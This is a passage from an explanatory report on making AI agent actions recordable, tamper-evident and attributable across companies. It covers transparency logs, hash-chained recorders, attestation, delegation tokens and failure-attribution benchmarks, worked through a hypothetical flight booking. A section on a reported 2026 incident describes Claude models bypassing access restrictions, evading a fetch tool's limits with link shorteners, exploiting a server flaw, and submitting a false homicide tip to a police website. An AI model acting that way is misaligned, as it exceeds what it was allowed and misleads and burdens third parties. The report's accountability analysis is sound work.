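A transparency log gives that job to a separate service. Browsers already rely on such logs to expose certificates issued without the website owner's knowledge. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version called SCITT, which the IETF published as a standard in June 2026. SCITT was designed mainly for statements about software, such as lists of components, but it can also record statements about an agent's actions. B could use it for the booking as follows.

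1. B signs a statement that contains the record of the booking or only its hash.
2. The log service checks B's signature and applies its published rules for accepting statements.
3. The service adds the statement to its log.
4. It returns a log receipt, which contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature.

Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline, even years later. The service must keep its log append-only, which means it can't change, delete or reorder entries, and it must show everyone the same log. It must also record its acceptance rules in the log, so an auditor can repeat the checks the service made at the time.

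A dishonest service could still keep two logs, showing Ana one that includes B's record and C one that omits it. Both inclusion proofs would work. Somebody would detect the deception only by comparing the two roots or asking for proof that one log extended the other. SCITT requires every service to provide inclusion proofs but makes proofs of extension optional.

A log receipt is most useful if B registers the record promptly. If B does so at 14:03, it can't replace the record after Ana complains. But B could also alter the record overnight and register it the next morning, and the receipt would then protect the altered version. The registration time would at least show the delay. The order of entries in the log may also differ from the order in which companies signed them.

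For Agent Action Capsules, the log receives only the Capsule's 32-byte identifier, a hash of its contents, so the log's operator doesn't see the fare or the route. But if B deletes the Capsule itself, the receipt proves only that B registered something. Action State Group writes the format and the software that checks it, and also runs a public log for these identifiers. SCITT allows several receipts for one statement, so a cautious user could also register with an unrelated service.

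Receipts can also outlast the signature method that protects them. Mih suggests registering old receipts again with a newer method. This has to happen before the old method fails, because afterwards nobody could tell an old receipt from a new forgery.

The standard way to submit statements to these logs was less settled than the architecture. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes the interface, was still a working-group draft in May.

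### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these methods in a working system, the Agent Flight Recorder, and measured each layer separately. The recorder intercepts each tool call, encodes the record in a fixed binary form and links it to the previous record in a hash chain. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree, combines the tree's root with the previous batch's result and publishes the combined hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. The records and the encrypted messages stay with the operator.

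The researchers made four kinds of change at ten places in a log of 10,000 synthetic events and measured what share of the changes each layer detected.

| Change | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | All layers, with blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
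| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain revealed every edit and deletion except those to the last event, because no later entry contained that event's hash. The final row matters most in a dispute like Ana's. B would be more likely to produce a complete second log than to edit one record, since an edit would break the chain and an investigator could find the break. The second log would pass every internal check, and only the earlier hash on the blockchain exposed such a replacement.

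The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event in total, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for the plain JSON log in the same test. The median doesn't reflect the roughly 30 milliseconds spent at the end of each batch building the tree and signing the blockchain entry. Spread over 100 events, this batch work raises the average to roughly 350 microseconds. That is still short compared with a two-second booking, and a finished product could do the batch work in the background.

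The team also replayed 38 events from real coding agents, and the full system added a median of about 14 microseconds to plain logging. None of those events involved delegation or approval.

Publishing more often costs more but leaves less time to rewrite the records. The researchers measured 100 transactions on a test network and estimated the cost of protecting 100,000 events. The cheaper option in their table is a second-layer network, which bundles many transactions before recording them on Ethereum.

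| Events per batch | Time open to rewriting, at one event per second | Cost on a second-layer network | Cost on Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

An agent that made only 20 calls a minute would need five minutes to fill a batch of 100. B could rewrite the booking during that time, or for longer if it deliberately delayed publication, so somebody has to watch for late entries.

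Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain suits disputes between companies because they needn't agree in advance on whose log to trust. This advantage is limited because Ana would still have to know which blockchain account belongs to B's recorder, which B would have to publish somewhere she trusts. She would also need the record itself, which is not on the blockchain. The team didn't compare the system with signed logs or time-stamping services, so the results don't show that a blockchain works better than these. Other measurements are scarce, and a survey by Wang and colleagues found little reporting of agent traces protected against tampering.

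The recorder can't detect an event that never reached it. If B's software bypassed the recorder when making the booking, the chain, the tree and the blockchain entry would all be correct, but the purchase would be missing from them. An attacker who takes over the recording computer can write false entries from then on, although batches published earlier remain safe.

### What remote attestation adds

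Remote attestation can make bypassing the recorder harder. Attestation is signed evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of what software was running on a computer. For example, if B sends all its tool calls through a gateway that records them, attestation can help C check whether B has tampered with the gateway.

1. A protected part of the gateway's processor hashes the software as it loads.
2. C sends a random number, so that B can't reuse old evidence.
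3. The processor signs the software's hash and C's number with a key that B can't extract.
4. C checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a published version of the gateway.

This evidence lets C check that the gateway was running a version that outsiders have been able to inspect, so C doesn't have to trust that B left the recording on. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose such a gateway as future work, so their measurements don't include it.

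Attestation covers only the calls that go through the attested gateway. B might use the gateway for most purchases but buy Ana's ticket from an ordinary server. One way to prevent this would be to keep the password or key for C's booking system only inside the gateway, so that no other program at B could make a purchase. C would also have to refuse B's other logins.

An attacker might still extract the processor's key or exploit a fault in the published software. The gateway can also run as designed while the model behind it makes a terrible choice. Attestation covers the software that recorded the purchase, so it doesn't resolve Ana's complaint about the purchase itself.

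### Missing and false records

Mih requires a Capsule for every refusal as well as every completed action, since a log of only completed actions can't show that a safeguard ever worked. But Mih concedes in the draft that no verifier can enforce this. A company that refused a request and recorded nothing looks the same to a verifier as one that never received the request.

Comparing records can expose some omissions, as the mail gateway's log did for the fourth email in Zhao and colleagues' example. C's list of tickets sold to B's account could likewise reveal a missing purchase. But there is nothing to compare for a refusal inside B's own software, or for a warning that B's agent received from another of B's programs and ignored.

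False statements are harder to find, because a signature can be valid whether or not the statement is true. B's agent might record that no economy seats were left when it had never searched for any. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves only who made a statement. Another company can register a statement that contradicts the first, and both stay in the log for the reader to weigh.

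Even two signatures don't protect a record if the signers collude. Suppose B and C share a commission on business-class tickets and both sign a false record in which A's agent accepts the higher fare. Every hash would match, and a transparency log would accept the record. An independent recorder would help only if it had carried the real messages and had no part in the scheme, which is less certain if B chose it and pays it. Ana's best evidence would then be company A's own signed copy of what its agent sent, if someone can match it to the record from B and C.

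## Joining records held by different organisations

Joining records is fairly easy inside one company, because all the programs trust the same authorization server and one administrator can search all the logs. In Ana's case, however, company A's server issued the permission and airline C has to act on it, although C may never have heard of A. Afterwards, A, B and C each hold part of the record, and none of them can search the others' logs.

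*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) describes seven aspects of the problem of delegating across organisations and lists ten requirements for a solution, but does not propose one. It is an individual's draft, written for an IETF working group on the identity of programs that run across several systems.

| What is needed | Sides of the problem | Requirements |
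|---|---|---|
| Proof of limited authority | Agents delegate repeatedly; each acts for a particular person | No hand-over widens the authority; the sender holds the right key; no agent along the way can swap the principal; both agent and principal are entitled to the action |
| A way for C to check that proof alone | The issuer is a stranger; calling it every time is slow; permission can be withdrawn | C needs no prior agreement with A and no call to A; C's information about withdrawn permissions is genuine and recent |
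| A human decision, where one is required | Some actions need approval at the moment they happen | The approval covers this exact action and works once |
| Records that fit together | Each organisation sees only its own part | Each keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and others can combine them |

The last requirement is that all this works with the formats and protocols agents already use. Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism meets all the requirements.

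To illustrate the rule about entitlement, suppose Ana's agent asks C to change a booking. C should check that the agent may change bookings and that Ana may change this one. If C made only the first check, someone could trick the agent into changing Ben's flight. Giving the agent all of Ana's permissions would prevent that, but anyone who took over the agent could then do everything she can.

Approval is also harder to enforce across companies. Ana might want to approve any non-refundable ticket herself. Reece requires this condition to stay attached to the authority, so that B can't remove it, and requires C to refuse the booking if its software can't interpret the condition. A refused request must not use up her approval. Otherwise, if B's agent sent C a slightly wrong price and C refused it, Ana would have to approve the correct purchase again.

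The developers of two existing systems told Reece that their systems can tie an approval to an exact action. Neither system passes the condition that requires the approval along the delegation chain. In one, the rule is stored in the settings of the service that receives the request, so C could decide which purchases need a person's approval, but Ana could not.

### Checking without a call, and withdrawing permission quickly

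C could call A's server before each booking to ask whether Ana's permission is still valid. The answer would be current, but Reece lists three problems. The call delays every request, C can't sell to A's customers while A's server is down, and A learns when and where its agents use their authority. Reece therefore requires that C be able to decide whether to accept a request using only what arrives with it and what C has already stored, including information about withdrawn permissions.

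A stored list of cancelled permissions misses the latest cancellations, so Reece wants C to set a maximum age for its list and refuse requests when the list is older. If the limit is ten minutes and A signed the list at 14:00, Ana's permission could keep working until 14:10 even if she cancelled it at 14:01.

The same limit determines how long C can keep serving A's customers if A's server fails. If the server stops just after it signs the 14:00 list, C can sell to those customers until 14:10 and must then turn them all away. A shorter limit makes cancellations take effect sooner but makes outages more disruptive.

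A ten-second limit also means more downloads, because C would have to fetch each company's list at least 360 times an hour. If C served agents from 1,000 companies, that would be 100 downloads a second, and calling A once per purchase might use fewer resources.

Reece suggests setting the limit according to the consequences of the action. C might accept an hour-old list for a fare search but require one no more than a minute old for a purchase. C only has to be able to decide without calling A, so it could still call A before selling its most expensive tickets.

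C should also record when A signed the list that C used. Without that time, an auditor who sees a cancellation at 14:01 and a purchase at 14:02 cannot tell whether C ignored the cancellation or could not have known about it.

### First contact with an unknown company

To check A's signature, C needs A's public key and a reason to believe that the key belongs to A. Reece treats these as separate problems. Getting the key is easy, because A can publish it where any company can look it up, without any prior agreement with C. Connecting the key to the real company is harder, because anyone can register a convincing web address and publish a key there. Somebody has to make that connection at some point, and Reece argues that no technical mechanism can remove this step.

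Companies can still reduce the work involved. C might let any agent with a working key search for fares, but sell tickets only to agents whose operator a certificate company has checked. Once C has accepted A's key, A can use it to sign the next one, so C can still recognise A after later key changes without another check. Reece describes this as doing the work of first contact once instead of at every interaction.

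The weakness of this arrangement is that if C accepted an impostor's key at first contact, all the impostor's later keys would also pass the check. Reece also warns that C's store of accepted keys becomes a valuable target, because an attacker who replaced A's key there could issue permissions in A's name.

B's trade account is convenient partly because it avoids first contact between C and A. C checked B years ago and knows where to send the bill, so if B vouches for all its customers, C never has to find out who A is. The disadvantage for Ana is that C's record then leaves out both her and A.

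### Matching the records from A, B and C

If all three companies keep records of Ana's booking, those records still have to be matched. To make this easy, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that agents pass an "audit context" with each request. One option is to put it in the headers, the lines of technical information at the start of a web request. B's booking request to C might include these lines, which use the proposal's provisional header names.

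```
Audit-Trace-ID:          trip-81
Audit-Parent-ID:         int-2
Audit-Actor:             agent-b
Audit-On-Behalf-Of:      ana
Audit-Delegation-Chain:  ana, agent-a, agent-b
```

The trace identifier serves as the correlation identifier, a shared label used to match records from different companies to one task. W3C's Trace Context already carries such a label, but Kühlewind and Birkholz think Trace Context needs to be extended to cover identity, delegation and the state of the authorization.

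When Ana complains, an investigator asks each company for its records of trip-81. At the two hand-overs, they should come in pairs.

| Held by | Record | Label | Hash of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Message sent to B's agent | trip-81 | 6b0f... |
| B | Message received from A's agent | trip-81 | 6b0f... |
| B | Booking request sent to C | trip-81 | 52ce... |
| C | Booking request received from B | trip-81 | 52ce... |

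The label identifies these four records among perhaps millions. The hashes show whether the sender and receiver of each message recorded the same text. Here the hashes match, so if A's message contains all three of Ana's conditions and the booking request contains none of them, the conditions were lost inside B.

Anyone can copy a label, so Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that when agent A asks agent B to act, B also store the hash of the event in A's log that led to B's action. B's record would then point to one exact entry, and A couldn't later substitute a different one. For work that crosses company boundaries, they also recommend a signed token that states the scope of the delegated authority.

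### When the link breaks at B

B's software might drop the label, perhaps because an older program in the middle discards headers it doesn't recognise. C's record of the booking then contains no reference to trip-81. The ticket number can often still link the records, since it appears in C's records, in C's reply to B and on Ana's PDF.

A fare search produces no ticket number. If B's agents sent C 500 searches for the same route that afternoon, the investigator could use the time and search terms to narrow them down, but possibly not to one. In that case, the investigator could identify the purchase but not C's record of the fares that B's agent saw before making it.

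B might also identify itself to C with an API key, which works like a password for B's whole account. C would know the request came from B, but not which of B's agents sent it, or whether an employee did. B could still add "trip-81" and Ana's name, but C would be relying on B's claims when it recorded them.

Even if B adds a valid token from Ana, the token may play no part in C's decision, because the API key alone is enough to buy the ticket. Reece distinguishes between an agent that uses delegated authority correctly, one that misuses it within its limits, and one that acts by another route. The proposed requirements cover only delegated authority. If checking software can't rule out another route, Reece wants it to report an indeterminate result on whether the delegation governed the action.

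Finally, B might refuse to show anyone its records. If the label reached C, A and C can still join theirs. The joined record would contain Ana's conditions and the booking, with a visible gap where B's records should be. If B had replaced the label with one of its own, A and C could match their records only by the ticket number.

Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened. Publishing a record's hash also doesn't force anyone to disclose the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a hash on a blockchain shows that a record exists, but companies need a separate agreement about who stores the record and who may see it.

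Organisations can prepare for a refusal by exchanging records before there is a dispute. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe agents that send their records to each other's stores as they work, over the connection they already use. A would then have B's account of the task before Ana complained. B could still leave things out or lie, but if it had signed the records, it couldn't replace them with a more favourable account later.

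### What shared identifiers reveal

The information that helps an investigator also helps anyone else who receives it. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared label reveals that a larger task exists and roughly how big it is. The parent identifiers reveal its structure, and the delegation chain reveals everyone who took part earlier, by name or pseudonym. They note that people already use this kind of tracing data to profile accounts and to scout systems for attack.

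For example, C could count 40 fare searches under trip-81 and conclude that the customer was keen to travel. It could see that A sends customers to B and offer A a better deal. If B's agent used the same label to book a hotel, the hotel and the airline could compare their records and discover that they had the same customer.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several remedies, each of which makes an investigation depend on somebody's help.

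| Remedy | In Ana's case | What C can still see | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise identifiers | A and B use "trip-81", while B and C use "k-502" | Which of B's requests belong together | B's table connecting the two labels |
| Opaque reference at the boundary | B replaces the names in the chain with a code | That somebody came before B | B's key to the code |
| Hashes in place of content | The record contains a hash of the conversation | That a conversation took place, and when | The original text from whoever kept it |
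| Encryption to an auditor | B encrypts "trip-81" so that only a chosen auditor can read it | A field it can't read | The auditor's private key |

Pairwise identifiers and opaque references protect Ana's privacy well, but they give B control over the link. If B refuses to cooperate or loses its table, it becomes hard to connect her conditions to her ticket. These methods are therefore a poor choice on their own for the company most likely to be in dispute.

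A combination could work better. B and C could use their own label for everyday purposes, and each request could also carry a copy of "trip-81" encrypted for an independent auditor. C would keep that copy without being able to read it, so the auditor could join the records without B's table. B would have to encrypt the label separately for each recipient so that each copy is different, because if the airline and the hotel received the same encrypted text, they could match their records without reading the label.

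The companies would still have to agree on an auditor before anything went wrong, which is difficult when their agents have not interacted before. B could also put meaningless data in the encrypted field, and C would have no way to notice. The auditor would find out only when opening the field, perhaps months later.

### Deletion and append-only logs

Privacy law can require companies to delete personal data, which an append-only log doesn't allow. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. A company that has passed the data on must normally tell each recipient about the erasure. There are exceptions, for example when a company needs the data for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep it. B could probably keep Ana's booking records during the dispute over the ticket, so the conflict between erasure and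 the log is more likely to arise afterwards.

The usual compromise is to put only a hash in the permanent log and keep the text in ordinary storage. The company can then delete the text and the secret random value that protects short texts from guessing.

Another method is to encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key when the record must be deleted. Backup copies that the company may have forgotten also become unreadable. This works only if nobody can recreate the key. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, keys can be recreated because the recorder calculates a key for each batch of events from one master secret, and each event's key from the batch key.

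```
batch key  =  function of (master secret, batch number)
event key  =  function of (batch key, event number)
```

If B destroyed the key to Ana's booking, it could calculate the same key again. To make the booking unreadable, B would have to destroy both the batch key and the master secret, and would then lose access to everybody else's records. B would do better to delete every copy it has of the encrypted text, or to use an independent random key for each event. Random keys of 32 bytes for 100,000 events would take up only 3.2 megabytes.

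The batch key also limits confidentiality. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who obtains it, for example through a court order, can read every event in the batch. Their system can disclose events selectively only if the auditor accepts the individual keys.

After either kind of deletion, the permanent records still show the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity in readable form. For example, after B deletes the text, a reader can still see that B's agent used a booking tool at 14:02. If B's accounts link that time to Ana, the entry may still count as personal data.

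Deletion is harder when several companies have copies. If companies A and B exchanged records during the task, B's deletion leaves A's copy untouched. B should add a log entry with the date and reason, so that an investigator doesn't mistake a lawful deletion for a cover-up.

### How PROV connects separate records

PROV's designers expected several organisations to describe parts of the same history. PROV's basic tool for this is the bundle, a named set of statements, and organisations A and B might each write one.

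```
bundle A:records
  wasAttributedTo(A:request, A:ana)
  used(A:forward, A:request, -)
  wasGeneratedBy(A:message, A:forward, -)
endBundle

bundle B:records
  used(B:book, A:message, -)
  wasGeneratedBy(B:ticket, B:book, -)
endBundle
```

The bundles connect because both use the name "A:message". A program that has both can trace the ticket to the booking, then to the message and Ana's request. If B had called the same message "B:incoming", the path would stop there unless somebody added a statement linking the two names.

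The program also has to find A's bundle. *PROV-AQ*, a 2013 W3C working group note edited by Klyne and Groth, describes a method. A note is a suggestion and doesn't have the status of a W3C Recommendation. Suppose A puts its message at a web address and B's agent fetches it. A's server can add a line to its reply that gives the address of the message's provenance record, or of a service for querying that record. An investigator who has the message's address can then look up its history.

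This lookup only goes backwards. A knows that B fetched the message, but not where B keeps its record of the booking. *PROV-AQ* therefore includes a "pingback", in which A's server also gives an address where anyone who uses the message may send the location of their own records. After the booking, B's software would send A a link to "B:records", and A could follow the history forwards to the ticket.

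The pingback is voluntary, so like the shared label, it fails when B doesn't want anyone to look at its record. Strangers could also send A false links. B could require a login to read its record, or change the record later if it hadn't sent a hash with the link.

### The Common Provenance Model

Biomedical researchers have a similar problem when a tissue sample passes from a hospital to a biobank and an image of it then goes to a computing group. *Lightweight Distributed Provenance Model for Complex Real-world Environments* (Wittner, Mascia and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with an early version of what is now the Common Provenance Model.

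In their model, each institution writes a PROV bundle about its own part of the work. Entities called connectors represent whatever passes between institutions, such as the sample or a set of images. The connectors refer to the neighbouring institution's bundle, so a program can follow the chain from one institution to the next. Every bundle has the same simple backbone of connectors and a main activity. The details of the laboratory work attach to this backbone, so a reader can follow the chain without seeing or understanding them.

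The researchers demonstrated the model on a real research pipeline, which ran from collecting a specimen, through processing, storage and examination under a microscope, to training an AI model to detect tumours in the images. This showed that PROV can describe a chain across very different kinds of work. The demonstration did not test what happens when one institution lies or refuses to answer.

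The backbone would suit Ana's booking well. The message from A and the booking request to C would be B's connectors, with "handle trip-81" as the main activity between them. B could share these parts with A and C while keeping its fare searches and prompts confidential until an investigator needed them.

Other parts of the model would transfer less easily. Hospitals and biobanks usually know their partners in advance and want the chain kept complete, because their research is worth less without it. An agent may choose a partner within seconds, and that partner may later have reasons to hide something. An agent can also send the same message to ten others, whereas a physical sample can be in only one place at a time. Because the model builds on PROV, companies would still need to add limits, expiry times and approvals.

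### Claude and the police tip form

The cases so far assume that the companies involved know they took part in the same task. An incident in 2026 shows what can happen when the recipient doesn't know that an agent was involved.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

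In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's report, the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

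Both sides then had a record of the same event, and for more than two months nobody connected them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its own test logs |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of the discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date of the notification. On these dates, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, and the police heard about it 9 days later, after 81 days in total. The police called the delay unacceptable.

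Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, after Anthropic's call, the police found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam. It had never reached investigators. The spam filter prevented harm here, but it may also catch real tips, and it gave the police no information about where the false one had come from.

Judging from the published timeline, the most useful record for the police would probably have been a short signed label on the web request itself, identifying the sender as an AI agent operated by Anthropic and giving the test run's number and a contact address. The police site could have rejected such a request automatically or held it for review. If the tip had got through, an officer could have sent Anthropic the run number the same day, and Anthropic could have found the matching entry in its logs.

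The browsing software would have to add this label, because the model was writing in the role of a witness and had no reason to identify itself. The police site would also have to read the label and store it with the tip. A full delegation chain would have added little for the police, since Anthropic both set the task and ran the agent.

An operator may not realise that its agent can reach other organisations' systems. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. If engineers labelled only the tests they expected to reach the internet, they would have left these tests unlabelled, so the label would need to be on by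 default.

Better records at the recipient's end would have shortened the 72 days only if somebody had acted on them. Anthropic already had the evidence in its logs. An automatic check for forms submitted to outside websites might have found the tip within hours. After the incident, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

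The link-shortening cases suggest adding a field for the address that the fetching tool finally reached. A log of the agent's tool call might contain only the short address the agent requested, while the site's own log shows a visit to the full address. To match the two logs, the tool would have to record both addresses.

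## What a complete record can say about fault

Suppose A, B and C kept every record of trip-81, nobody altered the records, and an investigator has them all. The investigator can read what each agent received and sent, but still has to find the mistake among dozens of steps. Researchers have tested how often AI models can do this.

### Naming the agent and the step

In the usual test, a program reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and step at fault. In most tests, that step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

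Who&When, the 2025 benchmark that introduced this task, has 184 failed runs, 58 from a hand-built team of agents and 126 from software-assembled teams. Experts read the logs and agreed on the answers. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the first programs found the right step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

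*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a model must give the location and type of each error in a run. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs, and the best model got both the location and the type right for only 11% of the errors.

Two newer benchmarks provide more information about each failure. TraceElephant, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), contains 220 failed runs and includes everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. *Who&When Pro* avoids expert labels by replaying successful runs up to a certain step and then inserting an error, so the source of the error is known for all 12,326 failures.

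The table shows the highest scores these and two later papers report for each full set of test runs. TRAIL's score is from 2025.

| Benchmark | Runs tested | Source of the correct answer | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built team | 58 | Expert agreement | 74.1% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, assembled teams | 126 | Expert agreement | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| TRAIL | 148 | Four annotators | Not part of the task | 11%, including the type of error |
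| TraceElephant | 220 | Expert agreement | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro | 1,251 | Inserted errors | Not reported | 91.4% |

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the 91.4% in *ReCast*. Their method records a language model's internal activity as it reads each step, and trains a small network to recognise the activity that accompanies a faulty step. For this test, they trained the network on other runs from the same benchmark. On the hand-built Who&When runs, the method scored 33.3%.

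Inserted errors also seem easier to find. Jin and colleagues gave the logs one step at a time to GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no special training. It found 64% of the inserted errors in Who&When Pro, but only 32% and 19% of the errors in the two parts of Who&When. Ana's case is more like Who&When, because nobody deliberately inserted one clean error into it.

The experts' answers are uncertain too. TraceElephant's experts initially had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

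A high score can also come from a shortcut. In tests by Naagarajan and Streif, a rule that always picked the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. In many of the failures the agent took no wrong action but gave up, and the convention was to label the step where it stopped. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than guessing.

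### Fuller records help

Chen and colleagues gave the same program two versions of each log. With only the agents' outputs, the program named the right agent in 54% of runs and the right step in 17%. Adding each agent's inputs and configuration raised the scores to 66% and 30%. An output-only log of Ana's case would show B's purchase but not A's message, so a reader could not tell whether B had misread the message or the message itself was bad.

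Knowing how the steps in a log depend on each other also helps locate the fault. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn each log into a graph showing which steps used information from which others. Their program then traces the failure back through the graph. On the hand-built Who&When runs, this found the right step 33% of the time, compared with 19% when the model picked candidate steps directly. On the other runs, accuracy rose from 29% to 50%.

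The model has to infer those links from the text, but a PROV record with accurate "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" relations would already contain many of them.

Early mistakes are still hard to find. In one of TraceElephant's three systems, the program found 52% of the faulty steps in the last third of a run but only 8% in the first third. An early mistake may look harmless until something goes wrong much later. If A's agent dropped a condition in its first message, the error would be in the part of the run where mistakes are hardest to find.

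### Testing a suspicion by replay

A log shows that B's agent read a message and then bought a ticket, but not that the message caused the purchase. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that no reading of a finished log can separate a cause of a failure from something that happened alongside it. They cite a study of 150 runs in which agents' checks often went wrong even when the run succeeded, so an investigator who found a bad check in a failed run could easily blame it for a failure it didn't cause.

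Their remedy is to run the experiment.

1. Restore the agent and its surroundings to the moment before the suspected step.
2. Let the agent continue several times with nothing changed.
3. Restore the same moment, change only the suspected step, and let the agent continue the same number of times.
4. Compare how often each version succeeds.

The unchanged reruns matter because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted failed runs at random steps without correcting anything, and 27.7% of the new attempts succeeded. They therefore subtract the success rate of unchanged reruns from that of corrected reruns.

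In one example, an agent handling late deliveries failed to send a customer a complete email. Replacing the email led to success in five out of five attempts, compared with one in five without the change, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model attributed the failure to the refund one step earlier and changed its amount, which led to no successes, compared with three in five without the change. A third correction, looking up an order nine steps before the email, raised the success rate by 60 points.

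Correcting either of two different steps could repair the same run, so neither step was the only cause. Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated online shop. The best model gained 51.3 points on average, though the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

### What replay costs

Canale and Soulis ran five continuations with each correction and five without, on runs that averaged 66 steps. They could do this easily because their shop was a simulation. B would need a copy of C's tool or saved replies from it, and saved replies stop being enough as soon as the agent makes a call it didn't make originally.

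*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits what the agent saw at one decision and replays from there instead of rerunning the whole task, partly because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. This could show whether B's agent would still choose the business fare, but not whether it would notice and cancel the booking afterwards.

Restoring a run exactly is also harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving it fixed every mismatch.

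A fixed program made all the decisions in that test. A language model adds its own variation, and a customer who uses one over the internet may be unable to reproduce its output exactly. The investigator then has to compare success rates over many runs, which takes even more work.

When several steps contribute, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the credit with Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every order in which one could correct the steps. Suppose A's message lacked the price limit and B's agent failed to ask about it. Replays might estimate how often the bad purchase is avoided with neither step corrected, only one corrected, or both corrected, and those rates would determine each step's share.

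| Corrected | Bad purchase avoided |
|---|---|
| Neither step | 0% |
| A's message only | 60% |
| B's failure to ask only | 20% |
| Both | 100% |

Correcting A's message adds 60 points if done first and 80 if done second, so A's share is the average, 70. B's share is the average of 20 and 40, which is 30. The method's developer has validated it only on synthetic cases. The shares also depend on the choice of steps to test, and they do not determine how the companies should split the bill.

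### Two versions of Ana's booking

C's record of the booking would be the same in both of these versions.

| | B misreads the request | A passes it on wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Refundable, economy, under 300 euros | Refundable, economy, under 300 euros |
| A's message to B | All three conditions | "Book Ana a flight on this route today" |
| B's agent's plan | Buy the best seat available | Buy the best seat available |
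| Booking | Business, non-refundable, 1,140 euros | Business, non-refundable, 1,140 euros |

Comparing the records is enough to show that the conditions disappeared inside B in the first version and inside A in the second.

The investigator would still need to test whether the missing conditions caused the purchase. In the second version, the investigator could restore B's agent to its state at 14:00:31 and run it against a copy of C's tool, ten times with the original message and ten times with one that includes all three conditions. If the agent bought the business fare nine times with the original message and once with the corrected one, A's omission greatly raised the chance of the purchase. If it bought the fare nine times with each message, A still made a mistake, but B's agent would probably have bought the wrong ticket anyway.

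In the first version, A's message needs no correction. The investigator would correct the plan instead, and check whether B's agent then stopped.

Both tests require a definition of success. Only non-refundable business seats were left, so no correction could have produced the ticket Ana wanted. The investigator has to decide that a good run would have ended with a question to Ana or no purchase, which is already a judgement about what B's agent should have done.

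Neither agent may be at fault, for example if C's tool described the fare misleadingly. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested a similar distinction in software engineering, between an agent's failures and defects in the task it was given. An AI judge that could run code agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. Weaker judges tended to blame the task for the agent's failures. A similar error here would shift blame from A or B to C's tool.

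Even with a complete record, Ana can't run these tests herself, because they require B's agent with the same model, prompt and tools, and B controls access to it. If the provider has since withdrawn that version of the model, nobody can repeat the original conditions.

### Cause, contract and law

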